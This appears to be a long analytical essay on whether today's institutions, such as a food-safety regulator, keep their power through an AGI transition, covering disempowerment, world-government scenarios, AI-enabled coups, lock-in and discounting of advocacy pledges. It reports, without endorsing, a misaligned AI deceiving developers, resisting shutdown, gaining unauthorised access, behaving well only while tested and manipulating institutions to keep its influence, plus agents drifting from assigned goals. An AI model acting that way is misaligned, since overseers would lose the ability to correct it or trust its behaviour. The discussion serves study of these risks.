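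Drago and Laine regard Norway's path as too narrow to rely on, because few countries are so well governed. The food agency needs to know whether its own country is one of them. A rich democracy with honest courts looks more like Norway before oil than like Equatorial Guinea, so judging by history, it has a decent chance of following Norway's path.

Oil-producing countries are only a partial test of the argument. Norway's government gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil, and it still needs teachers, tax officials and soldiers. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and educate people to work in them. AI might replace the officials and soldiers too, and it won't run out. It is also hard to infer causes from these countries, because bad government may make a country dependent on oil by stopping other industries from growing.

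Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, and they think the curse is taking hold if governments' sources of revenue start to resemble an oil state's. Such a change would show that a government had become less dependent on its people, but not how it would treat them. Natural resources supply about 30% of revenue in Norway and about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where nearly three quarters of people live on less than $2.15 a day.

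### A state too strong and a state made irrelevant

A government that no longer needs its citizens might dominate them, but AI could also leave a government unable to govern. Bullock and colleagues call these failures the despotic Leviathan and the absent Leviathan, and give examples of how AI could affect officials, agencies and elections.

Strict laws are often tolerable because officials use discretion in enforcing them. Many drivers roll slowly through a stop sign when the junction is empty, which is illegal, but police officers usually let it go. Tesla's self-driving software learned the habit from human drivers. In 2022 the American road safety regulator had the company recall the software, since a regulator can see what a program does at every junction. If AI makes human behaviour equally visible, a government could become more powerful without any change in the law, by punishing every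 minor offence under laws written for officers who use their judgment.

Better AI can also make officials fairer. The US tax authority uses simple software to start audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners, because their returns are easy to check. As a result, it audits these claimants at a high rate, and Black single mothers are especially affected. Bullock and colleagues expect more capable AI to also handle the complicated returns of the rich, and to be less likely to start audits over small discrepancies.

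An agency could become a single AI system that runs as many copies of itself as it needs. It would be quick and consistent, but a few people could change all its decisions at once. Today, a minister who wants the food agency to approve a friend's unsafe product has to get past reviewers, lawyers and managers, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. If the agency were a single AI system, the minister might need to change only one instruction.

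The agency could instead fail to keep up with the people it regulates. Sellers might use AI to set up companies, design products and hide payments faster than inspectors can investigate, and billions of AI agents acting for their users could produce more activity than any government can follow. Information alone wouldn't be enough, either. Bullock and colleagues describe a trial in which software identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. The tax department still acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for handling the software's findings.

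AI might act for voters in elections. Researchers have experimented with "digital twins", models that predict what a particular person would want and could perhaps vote on their behalf. Bullock and colleagues suggest that if your twin were right 99% of the time, it might be reasonable to let it represent you when you are too busy. Elected representatives could end up overseeing the AI system instead of representing people.

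Even twins that are 99% accurate could be dangerous in a close election. Their errors cancel out if they favour each side equally, but if they all favour the same side, they turn a tie into a win by 51% to 49%. Whoever built the twins could cause this deliberately. Bullock and colleagues also worry that hostile groups could use widely available AI to manipulate opinion and undermine elections. A government will find it harder to get people to obey if they don't believe they elected it.

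Whether AI makes states too strong or too weak depends largely on who gets capable AI first. If governments and their contractors have it years before everyone else, the state could become too strong to resist. A weak state becomes more likely if individuals and companies adopt AI much faster than governments, as they have so far with many digital technologies. The food agency could face both dangers at different times.

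### How to tell whether it is happening, and reasons for doubt

Kulveit and colleagues propose several ways to measure whether people are losing influence. In the economy, researchers could track how much of national output comes from AI and how many major corporate decisions AI makes. In politics, they could track AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, the complexity of new laws, and whether democratic processes still change outcomes.

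Most of these measure how much a government depends on people, but Norway shows that dependence is only part of what matters. Legal complexity is especially hard to interpret because laws were growing more complicated long before AI. The best evidence that a government was losing power in practice would come from cases where people tried to change something. A planner could ask how often food agency reviewers reject an AI's recommendation to approve a product, and whether the product then stays off the shelves. At the national level, they could ask whether a new governing party still changes policy, and whether spending on schools keeps up as AI revenue grows. Gradual disempowerment would be well under way if governments needed people less, officials almost never overruled AI, and elections changed very little.

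The main objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing feedback that worsens the problem but not feedback that could slow it. People notice when they are losing jobs and influence, form movements, strike and vote for candidates who promise to stop it. AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. In 2023, for example, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded protection against AI.

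Jedlička also cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, as an example of resistance. Their case shows that people will resist, but it is weaker evidence that resistance works, because the government sent soldiers against them and the machines stayed. Kulveit and colleagues also expect some people to object, but think an AI-assisted security force could stop them. A strike therefore has far more force early on, while employers still need people, than it would many years later.

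Jedlička adds that countries will adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government controls its companies more tightly. These differences are a good reason to doubt that every country will lose control in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that countries that hold back on AI may become poorer and weaker than those that don't. The charity could still benefit if the countries that hold back lasted thirty years.

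The same paper warns that people can cause upheaval by acting on what they expect AI to do, a danger the other accounts mostly miss. Depositors can ruin a healthy bank in a similar way, by all withdrawing their money at once. If millions of people come to believe that AGI will soon make them powerless, a political crisis could arrive before AGI does. The charity's planner, who treats the three years before AGI as normal, would then be wrong about those years too.

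Another objection to the fear of gradual disempowerment is that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, makes this argument. The pessimists accept that people may keep the vote but doubt that it will still make a difference, and the argument, as it stands, assumes that it will.

The objection has better support in how rich democracies treat pensioners. Most pensioners don't work or fight, yet pensions are among the largest items in these countries' budgets, partly because pensioners vote. So people can get a great deal from a government without being economically useful to it. But pensioners live alongside workers who expect to be old one day and who still have the power to defend the system, and there would be no such group if nobody worked.

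Democracies have a good recent record of surviving attacks from within. *Why Democracies Survive*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, reviews evidence from 1920 to 2019 and finds that democracies that backslid survived more often than they broke down. High economic development and competition between parties helped them survive. The article predicts that old democracies will stay democratic unless material conditions become more favourable to autocracy.

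The disagreement is about that last condition. In the period studied, most countries became rich through their people's work, so the evidence can't easily separate the effect of wealth from the effect of needing workers. Oil-rich monarchies, which are wealthy but not democratic, suggest that wealth alone may not be enough for democracy. AI might make countries both richer and less dependent on workers.

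On balance, the gradual route is a weak reason to expect the food agency to have lost its power by year eight. AI would first have to spread through the economy, the civil service and the army, and people would still have several years to use their bargaining power. The gradual route is a much stronger reason to doubt that the agency's rulings will still matter thirty years later. *Position* concludes from this timing that governments should start taxing AI before they lose their incentive to share the money.

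### An AGI project that becomes a world government

Governments could lose power suddenly, even while the economy still needs people's work. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes in its note *AGI and World Government* (2026) how the first project to build AGI could end up ruling the world without setting out to. The note is marked as work in progress and gives no probability for this outcome.

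The argument has three premises. First, the project can make its AI do what it wants, and the project's governing board has the final say over the AI's instructions. Second, AGI sets off an intelligence explosion that quickly produces superintelligence. Third, nobody outside the project stops it in time. The project could then have enough of a technological advantage to disarm other countries, build an army of machines and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project alone would decide whether to hand power back.

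Forethought thinks the likelihood depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much of it happens inside one project. If the leading project is six months ahead of its closest rival, its lead at an ordinary pace is six months of progress. If AI research speeds up until each month brings a year of progress, the same six-month lead becomes six years of progress, even if the rival speeds up just as much.

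The lead lasts only while progress continues. If the leading project reaches a limit, its rival reaches the same limit six months later, which may be too little time for the leader to take over anything. The leader also has to do most of the work itself, because another company that supplies its data centres or another country that supplies its chips can cut it off.

Forethought considers three kinds of organisation that might build AGI: a private company, a single government, and a group of governments. It thinks the company is the least likely of the three to end up ruling. The government of the company's home country can monitor it and, if it becomes too powerful, use the army and police to take control of it. Nobody has the same authority over a national government. Other countries could still threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, unless the leading government shared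 its AI. A group of governments would be even harder to restrain, since it would have more military power, fewer outside opponents and perhaps the entire chip supply chain.

The reasoning about companies depends on the government noticing in time. If a company's AI goes from human level to superintelligence in two years, ministers have time to find out and argue about what to do, but they may not if it takes six weeks. Faster progress makes a company more powerful and gives its government less time to respond, so Forethought's safeguard is weakest when it matters most. Responding would be harder still for officials who depend on the company's AI for advice.

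A planner could watch for several signs that this route was under way. The leading developer's advantage would grow after it began using AI to do research, instead of shrinking as competitors copied its methods. The developer would keep its best systems for itself and need fewer outside suppliers. Its government might take control of it, or rival countries might start making threats over access to its AI. Any one of these signs could have an innocent explanation, such as a company holding back a model because it is unsafe.

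The strongest reason for doubt is that an intelligence explosion may be too slow, too short or too widely shared for anyone to gain such an advantage. Competitors might catch up within months, and factories and robots take time to build even with excellent designs. Forethought lists this among the possible outcomes, along with one in which existing governments adapt to AGI without much difficulty. But it still thinks that an intelligence explosion is fairly likely and that nobody can rule out a very fast and concentrated one.

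A world government might not abolish the food agency. Rome let many of the cities it conquered keep their own laws and magistrates, because it cared more about taxes and order than about how they ran their markets. An AGI project with no interest in cultivated meat might leave food regulators alone for decades. The agency would keep its power only with the project's permission, but sellers would still have to obey it, and the charity's approval would still be worth having. Agencies that dealt with armies, energy or computer chips would be less likely to be left alone.

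Citing the possibility of world government, Forethought recommends that an AGI project have certain features, including control by several democratic countries. Its argument also gives national regulators a reason to care who runs the project. If the food agency's own government leads it, the agency might keep its legal authority while the head of government becomes able to ignore the legislature. If another country leads it, the agency might no longer be able to enforce decisions that the project's leaders oppose.

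### Seizing power without needing people

A small group could also use AI to take over an existing government. In the past, anyone who tried to seize power needed many other people to cooperate. In March 1920, paramilitary troops occupied Berlin and declared the politician Wolfgang Kapp head of Germany's government. The elected ministers fled, and the army would not fight for them. But civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days.

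AI could remove each of these checks. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a ruler who mistreats them risks being overthrown. Kulveit and colleagues point out that automated forces would weaken both of these checks, while better surveillance would make it harder for the public to protest. Automating administration would remove the civil servants who might obstruct a coup, and automating industry would make a general strike ineffective.

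Earlier changes in military technology give this worry some support. Drago and Laine cite research on bronze and iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have the best weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to equip large armies, and power and wealth became more widely spread. An army of machines under one person's command would be more like bronze, since a ruler would need to arm very few people.

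A planner could judge whether a takeover was becoming easier by estimating how many people would have to cooperate with an illegal order. That number would fall if a government replaced large parts of its army and civil service with AI that obeyed one office, especially if neither the courts nor the legislature could inspect the AI's instructions. A more urgent warning would be a leader dismissing the people who check those systems.

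Countries can prevent much of this by dividing control. An army could require several offices to authorise its machines, and its AI could refuse illegal orders, as proposals for law-following AI recommend. People planning a coup would also face others with capable AI, including foreign governments and companies. These are good reasons to think automation need not make takeovers easy. But they depend on governments building the safeguards before they replace people with machines, and a leader who wants more power has an obvious reason not to build them.

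A successful coup might leave the food agency untouched for years, because dictators usually need safe food too. But the charity would have to keep the ruler's support, since one person could cancel the approval without explaining why.

### Takeover by misaligned AI

All the earlier cases could involve AI that does what its owners want. Misaligned AI has goals that conflict with those of the people who made it, and a sufficiently capable system might take control to pursue its own goals. Forethought treats this as an alternative to its world government scenario, since a project that can't control its AI can't use it to rule. Bullock and colleagues note that such a system might manipulate government institutions to preserve and extend its own influence. If it did, ministries and courts could stay open for a while after people had lost control of them.

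Warning signs of an AI takeover would include systems that deceive their developers, resist being shut down or try to access computers without authorisation. Some of these signs could appear in weaker systems years before a takeover was possible. Their absence would be less informative, because a system that could detect it was being tested might behave well until it no longer had to.

The main objection is that an AI could take over only if it had dangerous goals and the ability to defeat everyone who opposed it, and if its developers failed to notice or stop it. Developers may learn to train AI reliably, or use other AI systems to catch one that misbehaves. If an AI did take over, a food agency's approval, a supermarket pledge or an endowment would not protect the charity's investment. The risk of takeover therefore favours projects that produce results sooner, such as a welfare reform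 that helps hens next year.

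## Could AI make an institution last indefinitely?

A ruler who used AI to seize a government could also use it to keep power, and a democracy could use it to protect its constitution. AI might therefore let some institutions last far longer than any in history, even if many of today's institutions fall first.

### Upheaval first, stability afterwards

Japan went through something similar on a smaller scale. Civil war broke out in 1467, and fighting continued on and off for more than a century. In 1573 the warlord Oda Nobunaga drove out the last Ashikaga shogun, whose family had held the title since 1338. The Tokugawa took the title in 1603, restricted foreign trade, kept the great lords' families as hostages, and ruled until 1868. Anyone who predicted in 1560 that Japan would have a very stable government within a century would have been right, even though the Ashikaga shogunate did not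 survive.

Lock-in is a state of affairs that becomes extremely hard to reverse for a very long time. A commenter on the forum post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* argued that we should expect something like it after AI. In the commenter's view, technological progress, economic growth and population change cause much of the change in institutions. All three will be very fast during an intelligence explosion and the expansion that follows, then slow down greatly, so institutions will change more slowly too.

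The weak step in this argument is the expected slowdown in technological change. It would happen if society reached technological maturity, the point at which it has made every major invention, but nobody knows how far away that is. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) describes the idea that history moves from early flexibility to later rigidity as contentious. The Tokugawa suppressed change in Japan, but people elsewhere kept inventing things, and foreign warships built with the new technology eventually reached Japan.

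### Removing the old causes of collapse

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues in detail that extreme lock-in is technically possible. It assumes AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, which is more than most definitions of AGI require. It then examines why governments have fallen in the past and whether such AI could remove each cause.

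| Cause of change | Past example | How AGI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | The Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
| New technology and social change | Printing helped Protestantism spread | Inventions run out, or one coalition gets too far ahead for a new one to help its rivals |
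| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop one | Loyal AI replaces soldiers and officials, and outnumbers everyone else |

The evidence on ageing is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would rule for only about four more years if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, ending ageing would not keep rulers in power much longer if they still faced coups and invasions.

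Most of these remedies work only for an already dominant power. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AGI-based institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. It could afford to have a loyal AI watch every person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and the price of computing has historically fallen at least sixfold per decade. They suspect that much less surveillance would be enough if the institution could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving to found a rival civilisation in space.

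### Copying goals and keeping them

An institution that lasts for millions of years also has to preserve its original purpose. Writing records only part of what its authors thought. We can't ask the Bible's authors, for example, about a moral problem created by a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole mind instead. This could be an AI that had learned in detail what the founders wanted or, if the technology arrives, a digital copy of a founder's brain.

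Digital error correction could protect the stored mind from decay. Suppose the food agency keeps such an AI on three computers, and each computer has a 1% chance per year of corrupting a particular piece of data. Once a year, the computers compare versions and overwrite any that disagrees with the majority. An error then survives only if at least two computers fail in the same year:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03% a year.

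With five computers, the risk falls to about 0.001%. This calculation assumes that the computers fail independently, but an earthquake could destroy all five if they were in the same building. An institution would therefore keep copies on several continents, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

But an AI can run without errors and still change its goals as it learns. The agency's AI would have to study foods that nobody had imagined when it was built, which might change what it counts as safe. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that, in a difficult case, the agency could start several fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and compare their judgments. It could also regularly reset its working AIs to a tested state, and have copies that had learned less supervise those that had learned more. An institution that still feared drift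 could ban certain arguments, halt philosophy, or stop technological progress.

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that AI could help an institution preserve information and defend itself against opponents. They are less sure that developers can give AI the intended goals and keep those goals stable, because they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, partly because it could choose to stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for trillions of years.

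Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that AI could make an institution last indefinitely, and say much less about whether anyone will use it that way. They do suggest one motive that doesn't depend on caring about the distant future. If AI makes wars and shifts of power come much faster, leaders may need unusually stable institutions just to keep power and stay safe for the rest of their own lives.

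### Do the effects of today's choices wash out?

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that preventing extinction is not the only reliable way to improve the far future. Some people who want to improve it believe that it is, because they expect later events to erase the effects of anything else. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in a single slot. In the past, rulers died, couldn't choose their successors' values and had their plans disrupted by events, but technology could remove all of these limits.

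MacAskill imagines Stalin training AIs to imitate his personality and putting a copy in every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. A democracy could protect its constitution in a similar way by giving an AGI the goal of enforcing it and reloading the original AGI to check later versions. MacAskill compares this to letting the US Supreme Court summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two of the constitution's framers. Lock-in wouldn't require a world government. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey it. Many countries could also survive side by side if defence became much easier than attack.

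He also points out that many people who expect most effects to wash out are inconsistent, because they still want to prevent an AI takeover for the sake of the far future. An AI that took over would probably build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who thinks that civilisation would be worse than a human one already believes that an event this century could predictably affect the quality of the far future, so they can't rule out every other lasting effect on principle.

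Lock-in could also start with a short period of security. A government that is secure for ten years might use them to secure the next twenty, then use those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After ten such rounds, the government would have lasted 10,230 years. If it had a 95% chance of surviving each round, its chance of lasting that long would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. But the chance stays at 95% per round only if the government's risk of falling in any given year roughly halves each time the period doubles. If the risk stayed at 5% per decade, the government would have practically no chance of lasting 10,000 years.

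MacAskill cares much more about whether values persist than about whether a particular regime does. He thinks the American founders might have shaped the far future if the United States builds superintelligence first and the institutions that follow are based on liberal ideas. Their influence could last even if Congress and every federal agency had disappeared. His argument is therefore better evidence that some of today's choices will have lasting effects than that the food agency will last.

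### Which of today's rules might get through?

A rule could outlast its purpose if someone copied it into a new constitution, a treaty or the instructions of an AI that enforces the law. Animal advocates have particular reason to worry about rules that keep animal farming going after people stop wanting its products.

The US government's practice of buying surplus farm products could last indefinitely. A 1935 law, passed during the Great Depression, gives the Department of Agriculture a share of customs revenue, and the department uses some of it to buy surplus food, including meat, for school meals and food banks. If cultivated meat becomes so cheap and good that hardly anyone wants farmed chicken, the unsold chicken will count as surplus, and government purchases could keep farmers producing it.

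Today, the department has a limited budget and some choice about what to buy, and Congress can change the law. The purchases would become much harder to stop if they were mandatory and an AI made them automatically under a constitution that was hard to amend. In a very rich economy, they might also cost so little that only the farm lobby would care enough to fight over them.

A general promise to protect historical practices could have a similar effect. Countries negotiating how to share power after AGI might agree that existing ways of life can continue, to reassure people who fear losing theirs. The agreement could protect factory farming without mentioning it. North Dakota and Missouri have constitutional amendments under which farmers' right to farm is "forever guaranteed". Voters can repeal those amendments for now, but if an AGI enforced the same words and nobody could amend them, the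 guarantee might last forever.

American rules are more likely than most to survive the transition if the United States leads in AI. A rule is also more likely to survive if it has a powerful lobby, costs little to keep and is written broadly enough to apply in a changed world. The charity's approval for cultivated meat has few of these advantages. It is a single decision about one product, and people drafting a new constitution could keep the whole food safety statute but forget the approval.

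Some advocates want to lock in rules that protect animals, but such rules could also do harm. The Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, which activists adopted in 2010, would give every being a right not to have its genetic structure modified in ways that threaten its integrity or health. A permanent version might prevent scientists from altering farmed animals to feel less pain.

### Drift, rivals and mistakes

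Recent experiments suggest that AI agents have become better at keeping their goals but can pick up bad habits from each other's records. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues found that every agent they tested drifted somewhat from its assigned goal during long tasks with pressure to change course. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated that study's stock-trading test with newer models. They told each agent to maximise profit, then sent it messages pushing it to invest in low-emission companies instead. All the newer models kept to the goal for 30 steps, apart from small fluctuations.

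Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from an older model that had already drifted, and several continued its mistake. Only GPT-5.1 stayed resilient across the different versions of the test. These short simulations can't show what an AGI would do over centuries, but they support the idea of regular resets, since the inherited record caused the problem. But a regulator can't discard its records, because it has to follow its past rulings.

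Competition could also change which goals are common among AI systems, even if each system kept its own goals. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this as natural selection. In their model, AI systems that help people have fewer resources for copying themselves. Suppose helping reduces an AI's growth by 5% per generation, and AI goes through 50 generations in one human generation. If people stop controlling which systems spread and don't reward the helpful ones, the ratio of fully helpful AIs to selfish ones falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8% of its starting level, in that time. Lo and Zhao present their results as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. A dominant institution could avoid the problem by deciding which AIs get copied.

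Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), thinks technology could greatly reduce the effects of death, natural disasters and disorder, but sees less reason to expect it to end competition between societies. That would leave rivals as the bigger obstacle to lasting stability. Competition might still end if one country gained a huge lead, if the great powers agreed to divide up space, or if settlements there proved easy to defend. Otherwise, he thinks, the most ambitious and aggressive societies might gradually take over, which would make the future predictable even though no government had locked it in.

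The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), he points out that firms, cities and nations can in principle live forever, yet their values often change. Finnveden and colleagues could reply that these organisations change largely because their people do, and AI could replace the people. It is harder to answer Hanson's point that software degrades over time, often because the systems around it change. A permanent institution in a changing world would have to keep updating its AI, which risks value drift, or stop the world from changing, which requires enormous power.

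A stable institution may also preserve its founders' mistakes. Digital error correction restores damaged data, including data that encodes a bad goal. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill warned that locking in today's best guesses could make errors that we can't yet see permanent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest one way to avoid this: make an institution resist all changes except those made through processes its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Voting would help only if voters could still recognise a mistake.

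*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes how people could lose that ability without any ruler intending it. AI learns from what people write, people adopt beliefs from AI, and their agreement makes both more confident. The study found a lasting drop in the range of concepts in people's messages to ChatGPT after OpenAI released new GPT versions. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that people came to believe more false things.

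### Getting through the transition

None of these routes to stability would protect the food agency between the arrival of AGI in year three and the agency's ruling in year eight. The AI needed for lock-in might take longer to develop than AGI, so Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that lock-in would be possible as soon as AGI exists. Some of the routes would also replace existing governments. For example, a world government would remove the risk of foreign invasion partly by ending the independence of the countries that might invade.

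If risk is proportional to the amount of change, an agency with a 1% annual hazard rate has about a 37% chance of surviving a decade that holds a century of change. Suppose the rate then falls to 0.01% a year. An institution founded at the end of the decade would have a 90% chance of lasting another thousand years, while today's agency would have a 33% chance of lasting that long because it has to survive the decade first. Even if the later risk fell to zero, the agency's chance would be at most 37%.

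If today's government did not create the stability that followed the transition to superintelligence, that stability would not be good evidence that today's institutions will survive. If the United States built superintelligence first and trained it to enforce current American law, that decision could carry an agency such as its food regulator through the transition and protect it for centuries. But a planner who counts on this is predicting that the government will keep control of the most powerful AI during the upheaval and choose to preserve the regulator. The possibility of institutions lasting a million years afterwards is not evidence for either prediction.

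## How heavily should work that relies on today's institutions be discounted?

A planner who is unsure whether the food agency will keep its power needs a way to discount its future rulings. Discounting means counting a later benefit for less than the same benefit now. Economists often discount because people may be richer later or dislike waiting. Here, the planner discounts because the institution may stop working before it delivers the benefit.

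### A normal era and a transformed era

*A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West, 2025) splits the future into two eras. In the normal era, a planner can mostly picture today's world, adjusted for trends already visible. In the transformed era, AI or something else has upended almost everything. Vaintrob and West treat the change as one shift to keep the model simple, though they think it may be gradual or come in several parts, with farming perhaps changing faster or slower than the rest of society.

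Their rule is to count effects after the shift as about zero unless the planner has a specific reason to expect them to last. Suppose McDonald's has pledged to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and an advocate expects the company to honour the pledge for only ten years. The advocate would then count ten years of better lives for hens and nothing afterwards.

The zero is an average, because Vaintrob and West think we know so little about a transformed world that most of today's projects are about as likely to do harm there as good. They therefore reject the argument that the stakes after AGI are so high that even a tiny chance of improving things justifies the money.

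That is a fair reply to someone with only a vague hope of shaping the distant future, but it fits a corporate pledge less well. If McDonald's drops its pledge, the hens are about as well off as they would have been without it, and if it keeps the pledge, some of them are probably better off, so the good and bad outcomes don't obviously cancel out. An advocate should give a pledge no value only if they believe that it almost never survives the shift or makes no difference when it does.

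Vaintrob and West expect little about the world to be the same in 2035. They also see some chance that the world in 2050 will be no more different from today's than the world of 1990 was.

They wrote the review after Anima International, an animal advocacy organisation, asked them for advice. They planned to spend two days on it but took closer to three. Neither worked in animal welfare, and they call the result "research notes with rough takes". They feel fairly strongly that advocates should discount for AI, but are unsure how much this would change anyone's priorities.

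### From 37 years to 9

To show how much the discount could matter, Vaintrob and West redrew one of the curves in Saulius Šimčikas's *Cost effectiveness of Anima International Poland*, which estimates how many years of benefit a cage-free pledge in Poland brings. For each year, Šimčikas compares how many of a company's hens would be cage-free with and without the campaign, then multiplies the difference by the chance that pledges still matter at all.

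Šimčikas guessed that pledges had a 1.5% chance per year of becoming irrelevant up to 2049, 2.5% from 2050 to 2150, and 1% after that. Possible causes included human extinction, the collapse of society, cultivated meat replacing farmed meat, and farmers breeding animals that don't suffer. At these rates, a pledge has a 69% chance of still mattering after 25 years and a 50% chance after about 37. Vaintrob and West's curve, which includes a rough allowance for AI, falls to 50% after nine years. They call their version oversimplified and don't strongly endorse it.

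A constant hazard rate of about 7.7% a year gives the same nine-year median. Vaintrob and West also mention a constant rate of 10% a year, which would put the median below seven years.

Šimčikas based the original rates partly on a public forecast of how many chickens people will slaughter for meat. It predicted about as many in 2052 as now, and 12% as many in 2122. But the forecast covered only futures in which humanity survives and keeps its developed society. Šimčikas made only a small correction for this and later thought a larger one would have been reasonable. When a commenter asked how to allow for short AI timelines, Šimčikas agreed that raising the yearly rates was one way.

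The fall in the median from 37 years to 9 makes the loss look larger than it is. Šimčikas thought the EU might ban cages by around 2055 anyway, so the pledge's later years were already worth little. A simpler pledge that makes its full difference for 30 years, until a ban would have achieved the same thing, is worth about 24 years of benefit at Šimčikas's rates and about 12 with a nine-year median. Its value therefore falls by half when the median falls by three quarters.

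### Separating timing from survival

The redrawn curve combines two guesses, one about when AI will transform society and one about whether pledges will survive the transformation. To separate them in a formula, let F(t) be the chance that the transformation has happened by year t, and let p be the chance that pledges still work if it has.

The lever can work in year t in two ways. Either the transformation hasn't happened, which has probability 1 − F(t), or it has happened and the lever has survived it, which has probability F(t) × p. Adding these gives the lever's relevance, R(t):

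R(t) = 1 − F(t) × (1 − p)

This leaves out the risks that institutions face without AI, which a planner can add using historical survival rates. Vaintrob and West's rule amounts to setting p at about zero for most levers. The table shows the relevance for three values of each input.

| Chance that the lever survives (p) | F = 0.2 | F = 0.6 | F = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
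| 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The date of the transformation matters much less for a durable lever. Raising F from 0.2 to 0.9 cuts the relevance by 70 percentage points if p is zero, but by only 21 if p is 0.7. Advocates who expect their lever to survive can therefore spend less time arguing about AI timelines.

Two advisers can also agree on a number for different reasons. One thinks the transformation has a 60% chance of happening by year eight and gives the food agency a 30% chance of surviving it. The other puts the transformation at 42% and the agency's chance of surviving it at zero. Both conclude that the agency's rulings have a 58% chance of mattering in year eight. After a run of AI breakthroughs, both advisers raise their probability of transformation by year eight to 90%. The first adviser's estimate that the rulings will matter falls to 37%, and the second's falls to 10%. They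 could not have predicted this disagreement from the 58% alone.

In the earlier example, the approval campaign was the better choice of the charity's two campaigns if the agency had more than a 30% chance of keeping its power in year eight. If F is 0.6 by then, the approval campaign is better even if p is zero, because there is a 40% chance that no transformation has happened. If F is 0.9, it is better only if the agency has more than a 22% chance of surviving the transformation. The charity expects AGI in year three, so F is probably closer to 0.9, and the charity needs to estimate the agency's chance of survival.

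### Six futures for a cage-free pledge

Lewis Bollard, who led farm animal welfare grant-making at Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed objection to the near-zero value in a comment on 10 July 2025. He sketched six possible outcomes for 2050 and asked whether the McDonald's pledge would still matter in each. The middle column below shows whether AI has transformed society in each outcome, a distinction the formula requires.

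| Outcome by 2050 | Has AI transformed society? | Does the pledge matter? |
|---|---|---|
| No physical humans are left | Yes | No |
| Humans remain, but they eat entirely different food | Yes | No |
| People eat similar food but no longer want McDonald's | Yes | No |
| Radical change, but McDonald's survives | Yes | Yes |
| AGI turns out to be more like the internet | No | Yes |
| No AGI | No | Yes |

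Bollard didn't think the three outcomes that make the pledge irrelevant were obviously more likely than the other three. In the fourth outcome, people still want cheap, tasty food from a brand they know, and the company has no clear reason to drop its pledge even if it has fired all its staff.

Only the fourth outcome bears directly on whether the pledge would survive a transformation. The last two are reasons to think the transformation may not come by 2050. If all six were equally likely, F would be 67%, p would be 25% and the pledge would have a 50% chance of mattering. Bollard gave no probabilities, but this is roughly what the comment implies. Someone could accept the comment and still think the pledge would probably not survive a transformation.

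West replied that even futures we imagine as fairly normal are probably stranger than we think. West argued that a rise of about 40% in egg prices already gives companies enough of an excuse to abandon cage-free pledges, so an upended global order and robot managers would give them an even better one. And if McDonald's could run without people, somebody would probably soon find a more profitable way to produce eggs than cages, perhaps a crueller one. The company could then keep its cage-free promise without helping any hens.

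West called these arguments speculative and defended a weaker claim, that advocates shouldn't assume by default that a pledge keeps its value. This is easier to accept than the claim that a pledge's value is near zero. The point about egg prices is also evidence about companies today, so it lowers the pledge's value in the normal era too. West agreed that pledges shouldn't be massively discounted if AGI turns out like the internet, but noted that some futures without AGI might involve a nuclear war, which would also be bad for the pledges.

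Michael St Jules, another commenter, pointed out that the pledge could survive and still make no difference. If automation made everyone very rich, shoppers might pay for cage-free eggs without noticing the cost, or support laws that require them. Animal advocates who had invested in AI might also pay farms to switch. So p should be the chance that a lever survives and still makes a difference.

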